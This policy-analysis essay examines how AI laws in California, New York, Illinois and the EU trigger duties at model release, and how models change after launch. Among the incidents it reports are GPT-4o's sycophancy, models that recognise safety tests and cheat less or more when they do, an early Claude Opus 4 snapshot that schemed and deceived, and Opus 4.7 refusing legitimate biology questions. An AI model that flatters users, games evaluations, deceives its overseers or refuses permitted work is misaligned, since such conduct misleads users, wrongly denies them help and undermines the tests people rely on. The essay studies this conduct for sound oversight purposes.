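Hochul's stated reason, in her approval message, was that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield (2025), *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The objection has some merit, because "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard for a $10 million fine, and a company would have struggled to say exactly when internal testing turned into use. But the replacement text leaves the standards to each developer, which is hardly more specific, and defining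 internal use more clearly would have been an easier fix than removing it.

The governor also wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, as JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill* reports. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step away from "patchwork policy". New York seems to have adopted its new definition, a pure release trigger, mainly to match California's and less because of the complaint about specificity.

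### The legal routes for changing it

In California, only the Legislature can change the trigger. The Governor's Office advertises the law's yearly review as "responsiveness" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), but the Department of Technology can only make recommendations about three definitions of who and what the law applies to, and "deploy" is not one of them. Earlier proposals were more flexible, though not about timing. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its computing thresholds from 2027, and the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer". Bommasani and the other experts had recommended ways to adjust thresholds and even replace the metrics behind them, but their advice was also about which companies and models a rule should cover.

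New York's office can do more because it can make rules. The law firm DWT expects that the Department of Financial Services may seek a leading role in AI, as it did in cybersecurity (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The office can't rewrite a definition in the statute, but it may be able to add a second trigger, for instance by requiring a report when a developer begins extensive internal use of a model or finishes a large round of post-training.

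The New York State Senate's text says the office "may consider" additional reporting requirements, so a company could argue that the office has no power to impose them. From 2028 the office must also report every year on any updates it recommends to the act. Unlike California's review, that report can address the term "deploy".

In the EU, the term "placing on the market" is in the AI Act itself, so changing it would take new legislation. The Code of Practice is easier to revise, and the Act gives the AI Office the job of encouraging and facilitating revisions. A new version could tighten the trigger points during training or fix the intervals between tests, but it would bind only the companies that signed it.

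### Whether copying has entrenched it

One of Lapowsky's sources complained that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that New York's copy would turn it into a ceiling. CSIS's comparison gives this worry some support. It found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. CSIS thinks these laws could be a blueprint for Congress. If Congress adopted the common text and overrode state law, as the Trump administration wants, a definition that began in one state would apply nationally and no state could improve on it.

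Copying also makes it harder for any one state to change its law first. If California extended "deploy" to internal use, companies would face one meaning there and another in New York and Illinois. They could then object to patchwork rules, the same argument that helped align New York's law with California's. According to DWT, the administration's policy framework also calls for overriding state laws that regulate "AI development". A duty tied to training or internal use looks more like regulation of development than a duty to report on a finished product does, which may give states another reason to keep release as the trigger.

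However, these laws have changed quickly. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and none of its original text remained by the end of the following March. Illinois made independent audits compulsory in July 2026, less than a year after California's legislators cut them from SB 53. Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, told City & State New York that the final deal proved "SB 53 is not the ceiling". Newsom also expects more changes. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) asks the Legislature to align the law with any federal standards, provided the protections remain at least as strong.

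Bores is right about deadlines, penalties and audits, but states that changed the trigger have narrowed it. New York removed the developer's own use from its definition of deployment, and Illinois widened the exception for outside access to include research. No state has yet enacted a change that broadens the trigger. A legislature could do so with one ordinary bill, which suggests that the obstacle is political agreement. This record is short, covers only three states and mostly predates the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't show that the trigger is permanent.

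Legislators who want duties to apply earlier would probably do better to add a separate duty for internal use or training milestones than to widen the definition of "deploy." SB 53 uses the word in several places, and a wider definition would force a company to publish a release date and a list of supported languages for a model that no outsider can use. California, New York and Illinois already impose a small separate duty by requiring periodic summaries of internal risk, and lawmakers could strengthen it without changing the definition of "deploy" that the three states share.

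## How models change after release, and what a release test can show

If a law ties its testing duties to release, the test results need to be accurate for as long as people use the model. They can become outdated when the company changes the model or the software around it, or they can be misleading from the start. Both problems occurred in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model.

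### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept training it under the same name. Over the next year it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each involving new post-training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

For the ChatGPT update that began reaching users on 24 April 2025, OpenAI added a reward to reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

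The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Its scores on automated tests generally looked good. The safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and they gave OpenAI no reason to stop the release. In an A/B test, where a small share of users got the new version, people seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each new model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, which was the only warning. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no launch test for it. It released the update because it gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions.

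By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A rule requiring tests before every update would not have caught this, because OpenAI did test the update, just not for sycophancy. A duty to publish information about safety testing might have done more. OpenAI described its testing publicly only for big launches, and it didn't announce this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Outsiders therefore had no chance to point out the missing test. OpenAI has since promised to explain even small updates and to treat problems like this one as reasons to block a launch.

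### Changes to the software around the model

A company can also change a model's behaviour drastically without retraining it. On 7 July 2025, xAI updated the software behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said an outdated instruction had mistakenly been included in the system prompt and led Grok to copy the tone of the posts around it, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

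The faulty update was live for 16 hours. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*. This explanation is only partly convincing, because a model with firmer safety training might not have followed the instruction. Still, any tests xAI had run with the old prompt no longer applied to the output people were reading on X. The company removed the old code and published the new system prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

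A release test cannot anticipate how a model's system prompt will later be altered. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents that year in which an altered system prompt reached Grok's users on X. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees.

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

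| Change | Live | Effect on users | Evidence before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | answers seemed less intelligent | tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | a bug made the tool forgetful and repetitive | the change passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use |
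| System prompt limits on answer length | 16 to 20 April | coding quality fell | several weeks of tests showed no decline |

The length limits show how narrow a set of tests can be. The prompt limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits immediately.

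Anthropic's direct API was unaffected, so a researcher testing the same models there would have missed the problems. The problems affected quality, not safety, and Anthropic had told users about the change in reasoning effort. But a company could weaken a safeguard by accident in the same way, and its users might be slower to notice.

### Measuring change under one name

Companies mostly report changes that went badly enough to need explaining. Outside researchers have tried to find other changes by repeatedly testing the model offered under the same name.

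Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had an AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs in 14 conversations with a chatbot, each 20 turns long. They graded the chatbot's replies for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. They tested gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with an earlier benchmark's mid-August results for the same model name. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

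Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and a different team did the August run. Differences in method probably don't explain the reversal, though, because GPT-4o's results on the same conversations barely changed between the two dates. OpenAI had not promised that the model would stay the same, since its name is an alias meant to match whatever ChatGPT uses. The change was an improvement, but it still means that a safety finding from August, good or bad, was out of date by October.

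Chauvin and colleagues ran a much larger search for changes. A language model gives every possible next token, or word fragment, a probability, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, and asked for one token back. They averaged each token's log probability over 24 requests and again over the next 24, then took the mean absolute difference between the two averages across tokens. They flagged a change only when this difference was both large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

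The study found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which people might expect to be the most stable. It found none among OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included a dated GPT-4o snapshot. Together with the results from Kirgis and colleagues, this suggests that OpenAI leaves its fixed versions unchanged but changes the model most people use in ChatGPT.

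The method can't show what changed. A provider may have retrained a model, compressed it to save money or just moved it to different hardware. When Chauvin and colleagues asked, two providers declined to give details and two didn't answer. The method's main attraction is its low price, about $0.14 a year for each endpoint, against $332 for hourly checks with a set of maths questions. A regulator could use it to decide when a model needs a proper retest, instead of relying on the company to report a material change. Companies would first have to expose the probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, did.

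A new version number is not a reliable sign of changed behaviour either. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three successive versions of Claude Opus on the same 141 biology prompts. The results for versions 4.5 and 4.6 were statistically indistinguishable. Version 4.7 refused 23 more of the prompts and accepted none that the earlier versions had refused. The extra refusals were of legitimate research questions, and version 4.7 was no better at spotting harmful ones.

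### The 2023 dispute about GPT-4

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest, but the argument over it still matters. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step and replied only yes or no. The older GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

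Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study measured behaviour, not capability. A model may have an ability and not show it in response to a particular prompt. They also found that the first version of the study had asked only about prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On their account, neither version could tell primes from composites, and the apparent collapse was a change in the model's usual guess.

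The figures above, from a revised study that added 500 composite numbers, still show the drop. But Narayanan and Kapoor excluded composites with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most had an obvious factor such as 2 or 5. The March version apparently recognised composites with obvious factors and guessed at the rest. Its replacement didn't check even for obvious factors, at least with the prompts used. The model's behaviour did change, but the results don't show that it lost an ability.

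The same distinction applies to safety tests. If a new version fails a set of hacking problems because it has stopped following an instruction, an attacker may recover the ability by rewording the request. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, by contrast, is meant to measure behaviour, which post-training can change at any time.

### How much a finished model can gain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by a large international group of experts, finds that improvements in models' abilities increasingly come from techniques applied after the main training run, including further training and more computing power per answer. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a model's abilities to stay largely the same after that run, which was a reasonable view in 2023 but is now out of date.

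In January 2025, for example, the Chinese lab DeepSeek showed the effect of applying reinforcement learning alone to a base model, the direct product of a main training run. The model's score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Having the trained model answer each question 64 times and taking the most common answer raised the score to 86.7%. Tools can also raise scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 20.3% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 24.9% when it could run code and browse the web.

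| What was added | Model and test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to reason step by step | GPT-4, March 2023, prime numbers | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek's base model, AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 71.0% |
| Most common of 64 answers | the same model after that training | 71.0% | 86.7% |
| Code and web browsing | o3, Humanity's Last Exam | 20.3% | 24.9% |

These numbers come from different tests, so they don't show which method produces the largest gains. DeepSeek's first gain is larger than an ordinary update would produce, because nobody had yet trained its base model to answer questions. Gains from prompting depend heavily on the model version. The instruction that added 24 points to the March 2023 version of GPT-4 added 0.1 to the June version, and current reasoning models work step by step without it.

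Still, some of the gains are large enough to move a model across a danger threshold. A release test that finds a dangerous ability will probably stay correct, since later tools and training seldom take an ability away. A test that finds no such ability is more likely to become outdated. The developer of a hosted model controls most further training and can retest, but customers may connect tools it never tested. Anyone can add training, tools and computing power to open weights, and the developer may not find out.

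### What a test can miss on the day

Time is the most obvious constraint. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the limited preview of GPT-5.6 was meant to allow for capability assessments. The preview lasted 13 days, less than half of the EU Code's 20 business days (about four weeks), though officials may have had the model earlier. The independent evaluator METR wrote in April 2025 that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with simple supporting software, and that it expected more effort to produce higher scores.

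Extra time helps only if testers use it to check things they haven't already tested. Anthropic tested its length limits for weeks and found no problems, then found one when it ran a broader set of tests.

Testers may also have the wrong version, a risk with near-final copies like those OpenAI tested for the August Sol. A similar problem can occur with the surrounding product. While Anthropic was looking for the Claude Code bug, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, even in builds meant for customers. The company now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

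Most outside researchers test through an API because it takes less work than typing into a chat window. Kirgis and colleagues tested both ways, with research assistants copying messages into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed a smaller gap and did somewhat worse in ChatGPT. Researchers therefore can't correct for the difference by assuming that models always do worse through the API.

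A model's settings can also hide a problem. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, so Kaplan then tested whether the models sought extra resources for themselves or complied with harmful requests.

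One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice even when three quarters of the training material was harmful, and looked worse only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same weights behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Readings of the model's internal activity showed the change even when the answers given with reasoning on did not.

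Kaplan concludes that evaluators should test models with reasoning both on and off, because customers often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. Anthropic made a mild change of this type when it reduced Claude Code's default effort. The experiment used small models and deliberately harmful training, so it doesn't show that flagship models hide problems to the same degree. But missing an effect of this size would be much worse than having to run the extra tests.

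### Models that recognise tests

Release tests are limited by the models themselves as well as by how people test, because models can often tell when a situation is artificial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this has become more common and has made reliable testing before release harder, since dangerous abilities could go undetected. Kaplan cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

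Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. Peralice did this work in a couple of days, used a single task for the comparison and calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, testers can't assume that a method that worked on one version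 will work on the next.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations with real users. All six models they studied behaved worse in the tests, although most people worry about the opposite.

The researchers think the gaps depend on what purpose a model infers for the test. The gaps were largest for models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line both identified the task as a test and hinted at what it measured.

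The comparison depends on how well Hsu and Arnesen matched the real situations to the tests, and it covers only one company's choice of safety tasks. It doesn't rule out a model that hides a dangerous ability on purpose. It does show that the error can go in either direction, so a regulator can't simply discount every good result by a fixed amount. Measuring the gap requires comparing test behaviour with real use, most of which comes after release. OpenAI has begun tracking this gap. A release report could be much more informative if the company later had to report how accurate its predictions were.

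There may be a way to reduce the problem before launch. Kaplan describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted during tests as it did with real users. Outside evaluators could use this method only if the developer let them work with the model's internals.

### What release tests have caught

Release tests have found serious problems while companies could still act on them. Kirgis and colleagues therefore go too far in writing that work on testing models for safety and policy is "practically for naught" when behaviour can change the next day.

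According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests before launch could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A test can be useful in this way without predicting a model's behaviour exactly, as long as it raises enough doubt to justify more protection. That protection can remain in place through later updates.

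Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, testers found faults in the model itself. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early snapshot schemed and deceived so often that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic's own testers found that early versions were too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. The company discovered that it had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent this, and it restored the data before launch.

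GPT-4o's staff testers had noticed something wrong, and OpenAI could have acted on their doubts. Their impression that the model felt off was better evidence than the automated scores, although scores are easier to defend in a launch meeting.

The Opus 4 case also shows why a report has to identify the model version behind each result. Apollo tested a snapshot that no customer ever used. Its findings were valuable because Anthropic changed the model in response, but that change also meant they could not be used to measure the released model. That required a second round of tests on a later version.

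## When a modified model counts as a new one

Any law that imposes duties when a model is released needs a rule for which updates count as a new release. If none did, one report would cover every later version of a model, but if every change did, OpenAI would have to give California a new report each time it edited ChatGPT's system prompt.

### Four kinds of rule

Legislators and regulators have written at least four rules that fall between these extremes.

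| Basis of the rule | Where it applies | What counts as a new or substantially modified model or system |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own criteria | California's SB 53 and the laws copied from it | a version that the developer considers "substantially modified" |
| Share of training compute | EU guidelines, when one company modifies another's model | a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute |
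| Effect on compliance or purpose | Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | an unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose |
| Changes foreseen at the first assessment | Article 43(4) of the same Act, for high-risk systems that keep learning | a substantial change that the provider did not set out in advance |

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover. The sixth, on keeping the framework up to date, includes how the company decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The company therefore writes its own test, but must follow it once it is published. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions of their models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so the public may never learn what test they used.

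New York's law has a matching clause. Illinois copied the duty too. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the Illinois act doesn't define "substantial".

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, but the report doesn't have to explain why the developer made the change. The developer does have to justify material changes to its framework. Commentators sometimes make the law sound stricter than it is. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), for example, combines the two requirements when it describes SB 53 as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification of an AI system.

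A guide on the legal site JD Supra, *California SB 53 — Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*, advises companies to define "substantial modification" in internal policy, and mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes. This is sensible advice, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. The company can work out whether it will cross the threshold before it starts, and a regulator can check the result against computing records.

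This rule is weak because it measures the computing power used to modify a model and ignores the effect of the modification. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may take a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, and connecting a new tool requires no training. The rule also never applies to a developer that modifies its own model, since the Commission treats all of that work as part of the same model's lifecycle.

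The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system such as hiring software. A change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the maker of a hiring tool retrains it to predict which employees will resign, the tool has a new purpose and needs a new assessment.

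This definition works well for a product with a specific purpose. A frontier model has no single intended purpose, so the half of the definition about purpose is of little use. The other half requires a standard that a modified model could fail to meet, and the American state laws don't set one.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use don't count as substantial if the provider described them at the first assessment and in its technical documentation. Medical device law has a more developed version of this idea, the predetermined change control plan. A plan for a frontier model could list the kinds of training the developer expects to do, the tests it will run after each round, and the scores at which it must stop and reassess the model. The plan could hardly list exact changes in behaviour, because developers often can't predict them, as OpenAI found with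 the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, commits the company to publishing a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. The analysis covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.

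An update that weakens a safeguard without adding ability wouldn't meet this test. Anthropic covers safeguards in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months for all models publicly available at the time. It promises either to keep its safeguards as the last report described them or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. The public could therefore wait up to six months to learn that a safeguard had been weakened.

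This policy is voluntary. For California's SB 53, Anthropic relies on a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so "significantly more capable" may not be its test under that law. When it announced that framework, the company also called for a federal law requiring developers to update system cards when they substantially modify a model, but it didn't propose a definition of substantial modification.

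OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, is meant to satisfy both California and the EU. OpenAI promises to update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", a phrase from Measure 7.6 of the EU Code. But it makes this promise only for models subject to the AI Act. The framework has no separate test for when a model is "substantially modified" under California law.

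SB 53 requires OpenAI to describe how it decides whether a modified model counts as a new one, but OpenAI has expressly limited its description to EU models. It could argue that the same test applies in California because its framework treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, but that argument is weak given the express limit. OpenAI did publish a second card for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but without a published test for California, nobody outside the company can tell whether it thought the law required it.

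OpenAI's framework also has a looser version of the Code's exemption from the six-month refresh for unchanged models. It requires only that a model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, and it leaves out the model's tendencies and means of acting. A model that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable could qualify for OpenAI's exemption but not the Code's. Because OpenAI has signed the Code, the AI Office can still judge the company by the Code's wording.

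OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is more specific about updates. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, if OpenAI's existing safeguards report doesn't address the risks at that threshold. Examples include opening a model to fine-tuning, releasing its weights or adding "significant new features", if the change makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". They also include updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

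The word "unexpectedly" causes a problem because a company can discover an unexpected gain only by testing. The rule therefore works only if OpenAI runs at least a quick test on every update. Under the newer framework, OpenAI "may from time to time" run such tests, for example when it releases an updated model, but it does not promise to. An expected gain might not count if it stayed below the next threshold. OpenAI already rates GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, so later versions could become considerably better at hacking before they approached "Critical".

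| Text | Operative words | What the company compares the new version with |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "substantially modified" | not specified |
| Anthropic's policy | "significantly more capable" | all models whose risks it has publicly analysed |
| OpenAI's 2026 framework | "materially undermined" | its reasons for accepting the model's risks |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | "no longer reasonably applicable" | its existing reports on capabilities and safeguards |

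"Substantially", "significantly" and "materially" are about equally vague. The comparisons in the last column differ more than these words do, and they matter more when a model changes in small steps.

A company can also change the test itself. *Silent Revision* (2026) collected the public safety frameworks of twelve developers, in 43 labelled versions and silent re-uploads, where a company replaced the document but kept the version label. Anthropic openly revised its rule for individual models on 26 May 2026, listing the revision on its website with a marked-up copy of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Under SB 53, the developer is also the first to judge whether such a change is "material" enough to publish and justify.

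### Small updates that add up

Suppose a law requires a new assessment whenever an update raises a model's hazard score, an agreed measure of dangerous ability, by 10% or more. A developer releases ten updates, and each raises the score by 3%. If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, no update requires a reassessment, but the final score is 1.03^10 = 1.34 times the original, a rise of about 34%. Ten updates of 9.9% each would raise the score by about 157%, also without requiring a reassessment.

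The solution is to compare each update with the last fully assessed version. After three updates of 3%, the score is 9.3% above that baseline. The fourth would take it to 12.6%, so the developer has to assess that version fully before releasing it. That version becomes the new baseline, and the next full assessment is due at the eighth update. The developer does two full assessments over the ten updates, and no version reaches customers with a score 10% or more above that of the most recent fully assessed version.

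A fixed baseline also makes imprecise tests more useful. A quick test that can be wrong by 4% in either direction can't reliably distinguish a 3% rise from no change, but it can detect a rise of 12.6%.

This approach requires extra work from the developer, which has to run a quick test on every update, ten in this example, even though most lead to no further action. The developer also has to keep the baseline version runnable, including its weights, prompt and tools, because tests change over time. A score from January's test can't be compared with one from a harder test in June unless the developer runs the old version on the new test.

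The rule would need some further details to work well:

- Each hazard needs its own score. In an average, a drop in hacking ability could hide a rise in help with biological weapons.
- Only a full assessment should reset the baseline. Otherwise a developer could start again from zero after a cursory check.
- Increases should count and decreases shouldn't, so that a company can repair a fault immediately. A compulsory assessment would only have delayed OpenAI's emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt.
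- A percentage needs a fixed danger line beside it. A 10% rise may be harmless in a weak model, while a 2% rise could take a strong one past a threshold.

Even with these details, the rule only determines when the developer must reassess the model. After two full assessments, the model's score is still 34% higher than at the start, and someone has to decide whether that increase is acceptable.

OpenAI's 2026 framework, like Measure 7.6, largely avoids the accumulation problem on paper. Anthropic's policy also counts gains cumulatively, because an update without a public risk analysis never becomes part of the baseline. However, a system card counts as a public analysis, so a superficial one could reset the baseline.

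SB 53 specifies no baseline for deciding whether a model has been "substantially modified", so a developer could adopt the weak version of the rule without breaking the law. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California and New York both count computing power cumulatively, including fine-tuning, when they determine whether a model is large enough to be covered. Legislators could extend that approach to "substantially modified" by adding one sentence.

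Anthropic once had a testing rule that didn't depend on a hazard score. In October 2024 it replaced its original three-month testing interval with six months of "accumulated" post-training improvements, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often but less thoroughly. Anthropic had also missed one deadline by three days.

The six-month rule now appears only in the policy's changelog. The regular Risk Reports serve part of the same purpose, although the policy doesn't require new tests for each one. A time limit is still worth having alongside a measured limit, because it works even if the quick tests miss a gain.

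### Hard cases

Many changes don't alter a model's weights, and SB 53 is unclear about whether these can modify a "model." The statute defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. That definition could include the prompt and filters around the weights. But the statute defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which suggests that only the trained network counts. On this narrower reading, none of the changes below would require a new report in California.

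The table shows how three possible tests would treat them.

| Change | More than a third of training compute? | Significantly more capable? | Weaker reasons for accepting the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | no | seldom | yes, if the old prompt contained a safeguard |
| Added tools | no | often | yes, if they go beyond what evaluators tried |
| Removed filter | no | no | yes, if the developer had relied on the filter |
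| New routing between models | no | depends on the models | yes, if risky requests reach a less protected model |
| Access to Mythos 5.2 instead of Fable 5.2 | no | no | yes, unless vetting makes up for the missing safeguards |

The system prompt behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 probably wouldn't have required a new report under any of these tests, because the frameworks cover catastrophic risk and offensive posts fall far short of that. A much less visible edit could matter more, such as deleting the rules in GPT-5.6's prompt on when to ask for confirmation, which help prevent harmful actions.

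A tool added after launch is best compared with the tools that evaluators used, even if customers didn't have them at the time. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI aims to test models at their highest settings and with the best available supporting software, and it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If evaluators gave the model a code-running tool before launch, giving customers the same tool later shouldn't require another assessment, but adding a tool that nobody had tried with the model might.

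Removing a filter doesn't change the model's abilities, so a capability test would show no change. SB 53 gives some indirect protection. If the developer promised the filter in its framework, removing the filter breaks the law. If the developer mentioned the filter only in its transparency report, the report on its website is now out of date. The law forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but the developer could argue that the statement was true when it was made.

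The website Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier release, routed high-risk questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had started sending those questions to a stronger model with fewer safeguards, users would have been getting a different service, but a rule about modified models would not have applied. No model's weights would have changed, and each model could already have had its own report.

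Kwon and Casper describe a similar problem inside companies, where AI systems that call on one another can behave in ways that none of them does alone. Lawmakers could address both problems by requiring that the release report describe the whole service, including how it routes requests, and that later changes be assessed against that description.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. By contrast, OpenAI's single system card for GPT-5.6 covers three different models, with safeguards adapted to each.

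When a company releases two such versions together, it hardly matters whether the law counts them as one model or two, because a single report can cover both as long as it explains how each set of safeguards performed.

The order of release can affect what a developer reports. Suppose a developer first releases only the protected version, with a report, and six months later offers the less protected one to approved customers, with no new training and no gain in capability. Under SB 53, the developer might conclude that it had deployed an existing model without modifying it, and publish nothing. OpenAI's 2025 framework would handle this better, because the change could make the earlier safeguards report "no longer reasonably applicable".

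Vetting customers can replace some of the missing protection. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among its possible safeguards, reasoning that approved users won't misuse the model in the ways it fears. The protection depends on who gets approved. A developer could start with 50 hospitals and security firms and later admit 5,000 companies after a lighter check. The weights, filters and product name would stay the same, but the developer's original reasons for accepting the risk might no longer hold.

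## Use before release: internal deployment and staged access

The tests for modified models compare a new release with an earlier one, so they don't cover a model that a developer has used internally for months without releasing it. Critics of the release trigger argue that risk can begin during this internal use, before any outsider has access.

### What models do inside their developers

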